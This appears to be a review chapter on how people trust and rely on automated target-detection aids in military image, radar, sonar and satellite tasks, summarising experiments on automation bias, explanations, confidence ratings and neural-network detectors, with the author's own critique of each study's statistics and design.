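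Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the contrast between the two sets to automation bias, since a verdict can serve as a shortcut only if it arrives before the decision. They called this evidence indirect, and it is fairly weak, because the experiments differed in more than the timing of the verdict. One measured decisions on individual slides, and the other measured a single choice between two complete sets of answers. Someone could use advice sensibly on each slide and still prefer to be paid for their own work. The stakes were also low. A student who erred on 20% of slides and had an aid that erred on 10% would gain an average of 50 cents by choosing the aid.

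### How errors reduced trust, and what an explanation did

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, reported three more experiments, with nearly 275 students. The students again tended to rely on themselves. They said they expected more from an automated aid than from a human one, yet they were more willing to reject the automated aid's good advice. The researchers explained this with what they called a perfect automation schema, an expectation that a machine will make no mistakes. Someone with this expectation will notice and remember each error. After 200 slides with an aid that is right 90% of the time, the 20 errors may be more memorable than the 180 correct verdicts, and the person will underestimate the aid.

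*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that followed trust over time with the same kind of slides. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

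The explanation increased trust even when the aid did not deserve it. This is not surprising, because knowing why an aid errs does not show how often it errs. The explanation seems to have worked mainly by reassuring students that errors were understandable lapses rather than signs that the aid was broken. More reliance on the aid will usually improve the results if the aid is better than the student and harm them if it is worse.

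An explanation could do more than this if it helped people tell which verdicts were wrong. For example, a user who knows that tree shadows can fool a contrast detector might double-check a "present" verdict on a slide full of trees but accept the same verdict on open ground. Such a user would follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The students saw each slide only briefly, so they had little chance to use an explanation this way. Designers of later displays that show an aid's reasons or confidence still have to ask whether this information makes people more discerning or just more willing to agree.

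### One kind of trust or two

Dzindolet's group mostly treated trust as a single attitude to the aid. Stephen Rice, then at New Mexico State University, tested this view by having participants look for enemy targets in aerial photographs. He varied the aid's accuracy and whether it tended towards false alarms or misses.

Two hypothetical aids show why the type of error might matter. Each judges 100 images with a target and 100 without, and is right 80% of the time.

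| | Aid that raises alarms readily | Aid that raises alarms sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 95 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| False alarms | 35 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Alarms that are right | 95 of 130 (73%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Silences that are right | 65 of 70 (93%) | 95 of 130 (73%) |

In a single-process account, a person has one general level of trust in an aid. Any error lowers that trust, and compliance and reliance on silence rise and fall with it. People could still trust these two aids differently, because false alarms might damage trust more than misses do, but the aid they trust more should receive both more compliance and more reliance on silence.

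In a multiple-process account, people judge an aid's alarms and its silence separately. False alarms make them less likely to comply with alarms, and misses make them less likely to rely on silence. Users of an aid prone to false alarms would therefore doubt its alarms but accept its silence, and users of an aid prone to misses would do the opposite.

Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, compared the two accounts using state-trace analysis. This method plots each aid as a point on a graph, with compliance on one axis and reliance on silence on the other. If one level of trust drives both behaviours, all the points must lie on a single rising curve of any shape. If people acted on 70% of the first aid's alarms and accepted 90% of its silences, but acted on 90% of the second aid's alarms and accepted 70% of its silences, a line between the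 two points would slope downwards, so a single level of trust could not be driving both behaviours. The method is attractive mainly because it requires no assumption about how strongly trust affects either behaviour.

Rice found that only a multiple-process account could explain his results. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, reached the same conclusion after comparing four models. Their participants looked for enemy targets in images like those a drone operator might examine and received the aid's recommendation before each image.

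These results are strong evidence that people do not have a single level of trust that governs everything they do with an aid, but weaker evidence that they have two kinds of trust. In the table, the first aid's silence is more dependable than its alarms, so a user who only counted how often each was right would behave as the multiple-process account predicts. So would the ideal user in Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, who has no attitude to the aid.

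The two effects are not always separate. False alarms sometimes reduce both compliance and reliance on silence, whereas misses seem to affect mainly reliance on silence. False alarms could do this by causing some general loss of trust in addition to their specific effect on compliance.

In *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, Rice and McCarley (2011) used simulated baggage X-rays to study why an aid's false alarms do more harm than its misses. They presented all the aid's judgements as text messages, so that false alarms were no more conspicuous than misses. False alarms still did more harm, but the difference shrank when the researchers worded them as neutral messages rather than explicit misjudgements.

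### Expertise, confidence and image quality

Most of these aids gave only a verdict. Spain (2009) added a confidence rating in a doctoral dissertation at Old Dominion University, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*. Spain recruited 115 students and dropped nine who always gave the same answer. Of the remaining 106, 80 had an aid and 26 worked alone.

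The students looked for soldiers, tanks and Humvees in simulated SAR images, where enemies always faced left and friends right. Each image appeared for one second. On three quarters of the trials, the aid then displayed a message that a target could be present, with a confidence rating of 25%, 50% or 75%. These ratings matched how often targets were actually present. On the other trials there was no message. Students then answered, rated their confidence in their answer and their trust in the aid's diagnosis, and learned whether they had been right. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each error. Each student did 96 trials with moderately distorted images and 96 with severely distorted ones.

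Spain also varied what the students believed about the aid while keeping its performance the same. Half of the aided group read that "Contrast Detector" came from a small technical college and had relatively ineffective algorithms. The other half read that "Super Contrast Detector" came from the country's top military research firm and was already in use in the Middle East.

The descriptions affected the students throughout. Before they started, they gave the "expert" aid an average trust rating of 4.8 out of 7 and the "novice" 3.6. The gap was much smaller after they had used the aids (3.3 against 2.8), although the two questionnaires were not identical. The expert description also made students readier to answer "target", which they did on 58% of aided trials, against 52% with the novice aid. They raised more false alarms as well (51% against 45%), and total scores did not differ significantly.

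Spain had expected errors to damage trust in the expert aid faster, but the trial-by-trial ratings showed no significant sign of this. In an earlier baggage-screening experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann, people ended up following a 70% accurate "novice" more than an equally accurate "expert". Spain suggested that the aid's confidence ratings may make its errors less disappointing, because an aid that reports low confidence seems less wrong when no target appears.

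The students responded to the ratings as follows.

| Confidence rating | Images with a target | "Target" answers | Trust in the diagnosis (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 2.6 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 3.1 |

A 25% rating was as useful as a 75% rating, because a student who always answered "no target" at 25% would have been right three times in four. But many students wrote that they relied on the aid only at 75%, because they thought it was wrong at the lower levels. They apparently took a low rating to mean that the aid was poor, when it was good evidence that the image contained no target. Spain proposed that designers replace "25% confident that a target is present" with "75% confident that a target is not present", but noted that people also handle negative statements badly. The wording may also partly explain the low trust ratings, since it is reasonable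 to put little trust in a message that a target could be present when the same message gives it only a 25% chance.

Spain treated matching as ideal, so people should answer "target" 75% of the time when the rating was 75%. This is a mistake when the image is nearly unreadable. If three images in four contain a target and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who always answers "target" will be right 75% of the time, while someone who answers "target" on a random 75% of the images will be right only 62.5% of the time. On severely distorted images with a 75% rating, students with the expert aid answered "target" 82% of the time. Spain counted this as too much compliance, but 82% was closer to the best strategy than 75%.

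The students started with 100 points and finished with an average of 127 on the better images and 109 on the worse ones. A student who ignored the pictures, answered "target" when the rating was 75% and "no target" when it was 25%, and guessed on everything else would have finished with about 124, well above the students' average on the worse images.

Their cutoffs moved in the right direction, with an average response bias (c) of 0.26 at the 25% rating and −0.54 at 75%. When both errors cost the same, the ideal value is

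c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the probability of a target. The students' average d′ was about 0.3, which gives an ideal of about 3.7 at the 25% rating and −3.7 at 75%. In practice this means answering "no target" to almost everything in the first case and "target" to almost everything in the second. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this kind of adjustment sluggish.

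Spain reported that the aid did not improve sensitivity, since aided students had an average d′ of 0.29 and unaided students 0.31. But this comparison could hardly have shown a benefit. Spain calculated d′ separately for each confidence rating, and the averages suggest that the group comparison used those values. Images with the same rating all came with the same message, so the message could not help anyone tell which of them were occupied and which were empty. The useful information was in the differences between ratings, which the separate calculations left out.

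Trust and compliance declined over the session mainly when the images were clearer. Spain thought students could see more of the aid's errors in the clearer images. This fits an earlier finding by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson that people lose more trust in an aid when it fails on something they find easy.

### Limits of the simplified task

The people in these experiments were mostly students who had just learned what the targets looked like. Jeffrey's Army interpreters had been trained to identify trucks by tonnage, and could use that training when they doubted a mark on a photograph. Spain's students had only an unrealistic rule about which way the enemy faced.

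The pictures were also a poor substitute for a sensor's output. Spain made the radar images harder by adding random pixels in Photoshop. On the real radar maps of the 1990s, the difficulty came from pines that looked like parked vehicles and from vehicles whose bright spots changed as they turned. An analyst can learn to recognise these patterns and which of them fool the software. Participants cannot learn such patterns from random noise, nor can they learn when to expect an aid's errors if the experimenter assigns them at random.

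Very short exposures also make automation bias harder to study. The image had gone by the time the message appeared, so Spain's students could not check the advice and had to weigh it against a faint memory. An analyst who accepts a label while the picture is still on the screen can check it, and may accept it for different reasons.

These experiments also cannot give designers one figure for how accurate an aid has to be. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier meta-analyses found that aids begin to help at 70% accuracy, but doubts that an average over such varied studies applies to searching for battlefield targets. An aid that is right 65% of the time could mislead an expert but help someone who is right 55% of the time alone. Spain's students were right about 55% of the time on the worst images, even with an aid.

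About half of the images in Dzindolet's and Spain's experiments contained a target. If only one image in 100 did, about 3% of the first hypothetical aid's alarms would be right, and about 12% of the second's. Participants who complied readily with the second aid in the laboratory might soon learn to ignore both.

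## Radar tracks, sonar and drone feeds, 2010s to 2026

In the experiments with photographs and SAR stills, people judged one picture at a time and usually had nothing else to do. On a radar display, a contact's position at one moment may reveal little, so the operator has to watch it move and decide when they have seen enough, as well as what they have seen. They may also have a second task, which checking the aid takes attention away from. Researchers have built testbeds with moving contacts, a second task or both, and used them to test whether people use an aid better when they know why it gave its advice or how reliable it is.

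### Finding the hostile ship

For *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), Patton, Wickens and colleagues recruited 128 people online to do a task that resembles watching ships on a naval radar display. None needed naval experience. The screen showed the participant's own ship as a yellow cross and six other ships as numbered green circles. Each time the participant moved their ship one step up, down, left or right, the other six moved too.

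One of the six ships was always hostile, and participants knew this. It either hunted the participant's ship by closing the distance or shadowed it by copying its moves. Three of the others headed for invisible destinations, and two patrolled in rectangles. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so one move wasn't enough to identify its behaviour. Participants made between five and 35 moves, then named the hostile ship and its behaviour. With six ships and two behaviours, a guess had a one in 12 chance (8%) of being right. In the group's earlier experiments, people working alone were right about 50% of the time. The task is hard mainly because participants have to remember how six ships responded to several of the participant's moves.

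From the sixth move, an aid coloured the most likely ship yellow. It counted how many of each ship's moves fitted hunting and how many fitted shadowing, and updated its choice after every move. In simulations, it was right 94% of the time after about 24 moves. The participant's moves could affect the accuracy of the aid's advice, which cannot happen with a photograph. For example, if the participant happened to sail in the same direction as a patrolling ship, the patrol looked like shadowing.

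Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining the choice, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of their last 15 moves. Everyone did eight trials alone, 16 with the aid and then two more alone.

The aid raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 75%. It also made people faster: they stopped after an average of 16 moves with the aid and 20 without it, and could make at most one move per second. The aid was right 87% of the time, so participants did worse than the aid alone, as in most of the experiments with still images. This gap is partly due to the scoring, which also required participants to name the behaviour. When they chose the right ship, they named the behaviour correctly 93% of the time. At that rate, someone who always chose the yellow ship would have scored about 81%.

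Participants chose the yellow ship on 87% of all aided trials and on 71% of the trials in which it was the wrong one. Patton and colleagues conclude that participants were not following the aid blindly, because 71% is lower than the aid's 87% reliability. This is true, but 71% is still a high rate of overreliance. Someone who ignored the aid would have chosen the wrongly highlighted ship perhaps one time in ten, or somewhat more often if the same patrol misled both the person and the aid.

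The averages also imply that participants followed about 89% of the correct advice. In 100 aided trials, they would then have made about nine errors by rejecting correct advice (underreliance) and about nine by following wrong advice (overreliance). Their sensitivity (d′), with correct advice as the signal, would be about 0.7, so they were poor at telling when the aid was wrong.

Accuracy was lower in the last two trials, without the aid, than in the first eight. The group that had seen explanations got 50% right and the other group 39%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patton and colleagues had hoped the aid would free people to learn what hostile behaviour looked like, but it apparently did not. Participants also stopped after about 17 moves in these trials, so the aid may have accustomed them to deciding early. Two trials per person are too few to distinguish a loss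 of skill from a change of habit, or to rule out that the explanations taught people something.

### Why the explanation helped so little

Explanations raised average trust in the aid from 5.0 to 5.5 out of 7, but had no significant effect on accuracy, the number of moves or how often people followed wrong advice (74% with explanations, 68% without). People read the explanatory sentence at first, since they paused for longer when it appeared.

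Patton and colleagues suggest that once the aid had drawn attention to one ship, people could usually see for themselves whether it was hunting or shadowing, so the sentence added little. They also suggest that people were busy remembering earlier moves, and that reading the sentence below the map took effort.

Another likely reason is that the sentence gave a count only for the highlighted ship. A count of 13 out of 15 is strong evidence if the next ship has 6, but weak evidence if the next ship has 12. Participants could not see how close the other ships came, so they could not easily use the explanation to tell good advice from bad.

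### When checking has a cost

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), a University of Michigan study, examined how people use an aid when a second task competes for their attention. Sixty students handled a simulated swarm of drones. In each ten-second trial, they used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, which represented keeping the drones level. They also reported whether any of four drone photographs showed a person. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, and switching took half a second. A threat detector announced "Danger" if it found someone and was otherwise silent. Students could earn up to ten points per trial for steering and five for detection.

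Every student worked with a detector that was right 74% of the time and with another that was right 90% of the time. Three groups received different figures about the same detectors:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all trials on which the detector was right (74% or 90%).
- Predictive values are the share of alarms that were right (54% or 78%) and the share of silences that were right (92% or 97%).
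- Detection rates are the share of threats that set off an alarm (87% or 93%) and the share of empty scenes that did not (69% or 89%).

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that there is a threat, and a predictive value gives exactly this. A detection rate gives the reverse, the chance of an alarm if there is a threat. To convert one into the other, the operator needs the base rate. Du and colleagues illustrate this with an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the chance that an alarm is right is

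(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%

People find this calculation hard even when they have all the numbers, and the students did not know the base rate, which was 30%.

Du and colleagues counted a student as complying only if they reported a threat after an alarm without looking at the photographs, and as relying on silence only if they did nothing and did not look when there was no alarm. In the table, the first figure is for the weaker detector and the second for the better one.

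| Figures given | Compliance | Reliance on silence | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 32%, 58% | 47%, 80% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 18%, 48% | 84%, 91% | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Detection rates | 33%, 55% | 38%, 60% | 9.9, 11.4 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied most on the aid's silence. Those who knew only the detection rates kept switching displays to check scenes that were almost certainly empty, and their steering suffered. They scored significantly lower overall than the other two groups, although all three detected threats about equally well. Compliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

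Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as ideal rates of behaviour, so that people should accept 97% of silences if 97% are right. They conclude that students complied too little with alarms. But as with Spain's confidence ratings, matching a probability is not usually the best strategy, because students cannot know which 3% to check. Another standard is how many points checking could gain under the scoring rules. Checking a silence from the weaker detector could gain at most about 0.4 detection points on average, because only two of its 26 silences were wrong. Checking an alarm could gain up to 2.3 points, because 11 of its 24 alarms were false. The students who knew the predictive values came closest to this standard, accepting most of the weaker detector's silences and checking most of its alarms.

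A later Michigan experiment illustrates how little overall accuracy can reveal. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, gave 130 people one of five detectors with accuracies between 62% and 70%. All five detected 80% of threats and correctly cleared 60% of empty scenes, so they differed in accuracy only because the base rate differed. This version of the detector announced "Clear" instead of staying silent. The counts for the two extremes, over 100 trials, are:

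| | 62% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a threat | 10 | 50 |
| "Danger" alerts that were right | 8 of 44 (18%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| "Clear" messages that were right | 54 of 56 (96%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The first detector's alerts were usually false and its "Clear" messages were almost always right, so its user should have checked the alerts and accepted the "Clear" messages. A user who knew only the overall figures would treat the two detectors almost identically. Because threats are rare in practice, real detectors are likely to resemble the first one.

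### Explanations that did help

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a clear benefit from explanations in another task with military vehicles. In each of 200 missions, 131 students decided which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, with each factor weighted by importance. Rain and other conditions along the route could change these values. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of missions. Students had 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

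For half the missions, the display showed only the weight the aid gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which conditions the aid had included, how it had adjusted each value, and which vehicle it rated higher on each factor. When the aid was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated a condition's effect. A student could find these errors by comparing the aid's graph with the map.

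With the fuller display, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, and reported a lower workload and more trust. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display now contained the evidence of the errors. Dzindolet's soldier-spotting experiments had left it unclear whether explanations make people more discerning or just more willing to agree. Here, students' sensitivity to whether the advice was right improved, and their response bias also shifted towards agreement. If they had only become more willing to agree, they would also have accepted more of the wrong advice, which they did not.

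Several differences between the experiments could explain why transparency helped here but not in the hostile-ship task. The fuller display did much of the students' arithmetic and showed the results for both vehicles, whereas the sentence in Patton's experiment covered only the highlighted ship. The information stayed on the screen while the students decided, so they did not have to remember it. Each student also completed 100 missions with each display, which makes small effects easier to detect than in Patton's comparison of two groups with 16 aided trials each. Patton and colleagues suggest that explanations may be less useful when evidence builds up over time, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

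Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested explanations in a task where participants steered clear of another ship. An aid recommended turning left or right and was correct on 28 of the 32 trials that required a turn. In the first of two experiments, 72 students read in the instructions that the aid took into account safety, efficiency and the rules of the sea, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. The students followed the aid's advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment, who had followed 71% of its recommendations.

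The aid had also changed, which weakens this result as evidence for transparency. The earlier version ignored the rules of the sea, and people followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. The new version gave some preference to right turns, so students may have followed it more because its advice was closer to what they already wanted to do. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give two groups the same aid and show only one of them the explanation.

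### When stated confidence is useful

A confidence rating estimates how likely an aid's advice is to be right, while an explanation describes how the aid reached it. The rating should therefore make it easier for users to decide when to check the advice. The results are mixed. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half the participants the collision aid's confidence rating for each recommendation and found no benefit.

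In the uninhabited-vehicle experiment, about half the students saw a label rating the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60% respectively. They used the labels, taking longer on "somewhat" missions and rejecting more advice, both wrong and right. But the changes on the two kinds of mission roughly cancelled out, and the group did no better overall than students without labels. The labels also did not make the fuller explanations more useful, although the researchers had thought a low rating might prompt students to study the graph more carefully.

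These labels were unlikely to produce a large benefit. Signal detection theory predicts that an ideal user who can tell the better vehicle from the worse with a d′ of 1.5 would be right on about 82.5% of missions knowing only that the aid is 75% accurate, and on about 84.7% with the labels. The gain is small because even low-rated advice has a 60% chance of being right, so the low rating should change the user's decision only when their own evidence against the advice is fairly strong.

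A rating is more useful when it separates good advice from bad more sharply. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which an aid helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some said they always rejected low-confidence advice, a sensible rule for that aid, though it sometimes meant rejecting good advice.

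Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested whether an aid's tone of voice and appearance helped people tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Through a simulated submarine periscope, 98 students viewed 96 ships and judged whether each was a warship or a merchant vessel and which way it was heading. A talking aid that was right half the time gave its opinion first. For one group, the aid's voice fell when it was right and rose, as if asking a question, on any part of the answer that was wrong. The other groups heard a monotone or random changes of tone. Students who heard the informative tone had a d′ of 4.5 for telling right advice from wrong, compared with about 2.1 for the others. Giving the aid a humanlike face instead of a camera lens made no difference.

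This is a very large effect, but the tone was never wrong. No real aid can signal its errors perfectly, so the experiment indicates what a perfect warning could achieve. The results for the other two groups may be more relevant to practice. Carter and colleagues made the aid right on all ships in clear weather, half of those in haze and none in fog, and right on 67% of near ships and 33% of far ones. These figures imply that, in haze, it was right about every near ship and wrong about every far one. A student could therefore have predicted every error from the weather and distance alone. All the students had heard that the aid performed poorly in haze and fog, especially at long range, and they received feedback after every ship. Yet those without the meaningful voice showed little sign of getting better at predicting its errors.

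### Searching the seabed with sonar

Sonar operators search seabed images recorded by underwater vehicles for mines and other threats. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gave 70 people sonar images, half of which contained a mine. An aid drew a box around suspected mines. It had two settings and was right on 83% of images in both. In one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Half the participants were told which setting was in use.

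Participants who did not know the aid's setting became readier to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms. Those who knew it kept a steadier response bias and trusted the aid more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. The instructions may have limited the benefit of knowing the setting, because they gave the false-alarm rate as a share of all trials when it was a share of the empty trials, which made false alarms sound twice as common as they were. The aid did not help much. Participants got 81% or 82% right with it, and 84% in a later block without it. They got 70% in their first unaided block, but they were still learning the task, so a comparison with that block would overstate the aid's value.

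Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 trained operators, all active-duty military personnel, who were awake for up to 24 hours and searched real sonar recordings with artificial targets added. Each did one session without an aid while alert and three with an aid that circled possible targets, including one after midnight and one the next morning. When alert, they found about 79% of the main targets with or without the aid. In the alert session with the aid, they accepted 27% of its false marks and rejected 22% of its correct ones.

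Fatigue did not reduce the number of targets operators found with the aid, but their trust in it fell. They also became more confident in their false detections, which made their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because commanders use operators' ratings to decide what to send to investigate. The experiment cannot show that the aid protected operators from fatigue, because nobody worked without it at night, and they might have found just as many targets alone. Each recording also contained only five main targets, so one miss changed a person's score by 20 percentage points.

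### How people learn what an aid can do

In the field, nobody may know an aid's predictive values, and conditions can change how well it works. Operators then have to judge it from experience. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modelled this process with data from 39 people who had done the Michigan drone task and rated their trust after every trial. In the model, each person has a running total for the aid's successes and another for its failures, and trust is the successes' share of the sum. Each success adds an amount *s* to the first total and each failure adds *f* to the second. If the aid is right a fraction *r* of the time, trust eventually settles at

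trust = r·s / [r·s + (1 − r)·f]

Most participants gave failures more weight than successes. Someone who gives a failure two and a half times the weight of a success would eventually rate a 90% accurate aid at about 78% and a 70% accurate one at about 48%. The model predicted people's ratings with a typical error of about seven points out of 100. But it weights every failure equally, whereas Rice found in experiments with aerial photographs that false alarms and misses affect behaviour differently.

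Guo and Yang also identified three patterns of trust. Some people adjusted their trust gradually, as the model assumes, some had trust that swung widely, and some hardly trusted the aid at all. Chung and Yang found the same patterns with their less accurate detectors, and the people with very low trust were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Chung and Yang could predict a person's pattern from personality and expectations with 70% accuracy.

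The model also weights old and recent experiences equally, which does not fit what people do when an aid's accuracy changes. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three experiments in which 260 students classified vessels on a map of coastal waters. The students gave their own answer, then saw the aid's advice and accepted or rejected it. After learning which answers were right, they estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be correct. In some conditions, the aid's accuracy changed without warning, for example from 90% to 30% and back.

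The students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy but never fully caught up with it. The aid's most recent answer had a particularly strong effect on their estimates. Giving recent answers more weight can help when accuracy suddenly falls. After 40 answers at 90% accuracy and ten at 30%, someone who weighted all 50 equally would still estimate the aid's accuracy at 78%. But when accuracy is stable, the same habit makes people overreact to a single error. Strickland and colleagues also describe rules that put more weight on recent events. In the simplest rule, a person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. With a fraction of one tenth, an estimate of 90% falls to 81% after one error and rises to 91% after one success.

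Trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do with an aid, as Drnec and colleagues had warned. The explanations in Patton's study raised trust without changing reliance, and in both of Pharmer's experiments trust was only weakly related to how often people followed the advice. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed people in the maritime sector, who valued AI support but worried about overreliance. Their answers do not measure how often they would follow wrong advice.

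A newer testbed may help to measure reliance on AI aids on a busier display. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, asked people to classify 30 vessels in 12 minutes as friendly, uncertain or suspect, by counting how many of seven features looked suspicious. The features changed twice during each scenario, so participants had to recheck vessels they had already classified. So far the researchers have tested 35 people without an aid. They classified about 81% of vessels correctly, recognising at least 95% of the friendly vessels but only 60% to 75% of the suspect ones. They most often classified the suspect vessels they missed as uncertain.

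Schulze and colleagues plan to add an AI aid that learns from human decisions and estimates its own reliability in each situation. They collected these first results partly to train it. If the results are not corrected before training, the aid could copy the participants' tendency to underrate threats. Its advice would then match users' judgements most often on the vessels they were likely to miss.

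## Satellite imagery and machine-learning detectors, 2017 to 2026

The software that marked possible Scud launchers in the 1990s looked for bright spots, which engineers had judged to be a good sign of vehicles. More recent detectors learn what a target looks like from labelled examples. They are good enough to search thousands of square kilometres of satellite imagery, and this has begun to change the analyst's job from searching the whole scene to checking a list of possible targets.

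### How a learned detector searches a scene

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that the team built at the University of Missouri. These sites usually have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post.

The detector is a deep convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of small filters to produce a score. During training, the program compares its scores with the correct labels and adjusts the filters to reduce the error, so nobody has to design the filters by hand. The Missouri network had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, so it needed fewer satellite images. Marcum and colleagues had only 94 Chinese missile sites for training, so they made 9,504 versions of each one by shifting, rotating and mirroring the picture and removing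 its colour. For examples without a missile site, they used places five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site.

In tests on images held back from training, the network was right 98.2% of the time. Marcum and colleagues then used it to search 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China, in four steps:

1. They moved a window 256 metres wide across the imagery in steps of 64 metres, which produced 19.7 million overlapping pictures.
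2. The network scored each picture, and they kept the roughly 9,300 with a score of at least 99%.
3. A second program grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate sites. It ranked the candidates by how many detections each contained and how close together they were. It discarded isolated detections, because a real site should appear in several overlapping windows.
4. A person looked at the candidates in order and accepted or rejected each one.

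At most 15 of the 2,079 candidates, less than 1%, were real sites, so a score of 99% did not mean that a candidate had a 99% chance of being real. One in five training examples contained a site, but the search area had only about one site per 5,500 square kilometres. Because most of the area was empty, the network could produce thousands of false detections even if it was wrong about only one window in 2,000. An analyst who read the score as a probability would trust the detector far too much.

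Other detectors draw a box around each object and give the box a label and a score. Small objects are harder for them. *You Only Look Twice* (2018) reports that its detector could still locate objects about five pixels across with high confidence. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) compared several detectors and obtained mean average precision scores between 0.2 and 0.8 for locating vehicles. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or marks false ones. The paper also found that using separate detectors for objects of very different sizes, such as aircraft and airports, was effective and took little extra time.

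The Missouri group later combined detections of a missile site's small component parts to improve the search for whole sites (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*).

### The missile-site search with and without the detector

Marcum and colleagues compared three people who searched the imagery by eye with six who checked the detector's candidates. The three unaided searchers averaged about 700 hours of experience with high-resolution imagery. Four of the aided group had none, and the other two had at least 1,000 hours each. The area had 16 known sites. An open-source list contained 14 of them, and all three unaided searchers found the other two.

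The people checking candidates saw each candidate in a box on a wide view, next to a close-up, and pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it. The table lists the people in the same order for sites found and for false reports.

| | By eye | With detector, novices | With detector, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time | 59.9 hours | 42.3 minutes | 43.0 minutes |
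| Sites found, out of 16 | 15, 14, 12 | 15, 15, 14, 11 | 15, 15 |
| False reports | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Average F1 score | 90.0% | 89.9% | 96.8% |

The F1 score combines missed sites and false reports:

F1 = 2 × sites found / (2 × sites found + false reports + sites missed)

Marcum and colleagues left some low-resolution imagery out of the detector's search, so the unaided searchers covered about 5,100 square kilometres more than the detector did. After adjusting for this, the team calculated that the novices were 81 times faster than the unaided searchers and about as accurate.

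The figure of 81 covers only people's time. Preparing and training the network took about 23 hours of computing, and processing the imagery took about 13 more. The saving in labour is still very large, and the comparison probably understates it, since the aided group had less experience. The accuracy figures are less certain. Each group had only a few people, and one missed site lowered a person's detection rate by six percentage points. One of the two experienced people was the paper's second author, who had prepared the other participants' reference material. The total of 16 includes only sites that were on the list or that a participant found, so everyone may have missed others.

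The speed is surprising because the research from the 1980s and 1990s advised designers to allow at most one false mark per screen, and more than 99% of the candidates here were false. But the novices took an average of only 1.2 seconds per candidate, and the alternative was more than 50 hours of searching. People seem able to tolerate more false alarms when they can dismiss each one quickly and the aid saves them a lot of searching. Missile sites are large and distinctive, which makes false candidates easy to dismiss, whereas a possible launcher under trees would probably take longer.

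### Why this was not a test of reliance

The Missouri experiment measured how quickly and accurately people could search. It did not vary the quality of the aid or record what the same person would have decided without it, so the experiment provides little evidence about when people follow a detector's advice.

The results give some hints about reliance on the detector. The four novices saw 15 real sites each and rejected five of these 60 correct candidates, or 8%. This is underreliance in the terms used for other aids, but one novice made four of the five rejections. Three novices each accepted one false candidate, all in the same part of the study area. Neither the unaided searchers nor the two experienced people made a false report there. The detector may have persuaded the novices that an ordinary feature was a missile site, or they may have lacked the experience to recognise it. To find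 out, researchers would have needed a group of novices searching without the detector.

All three people who searched by eye found the sixteenth site, but nobody in the aided group did, because it was not on their list. The network had detected it with a score of 99.999%, but only in a single window, so the grouping program discarded it.

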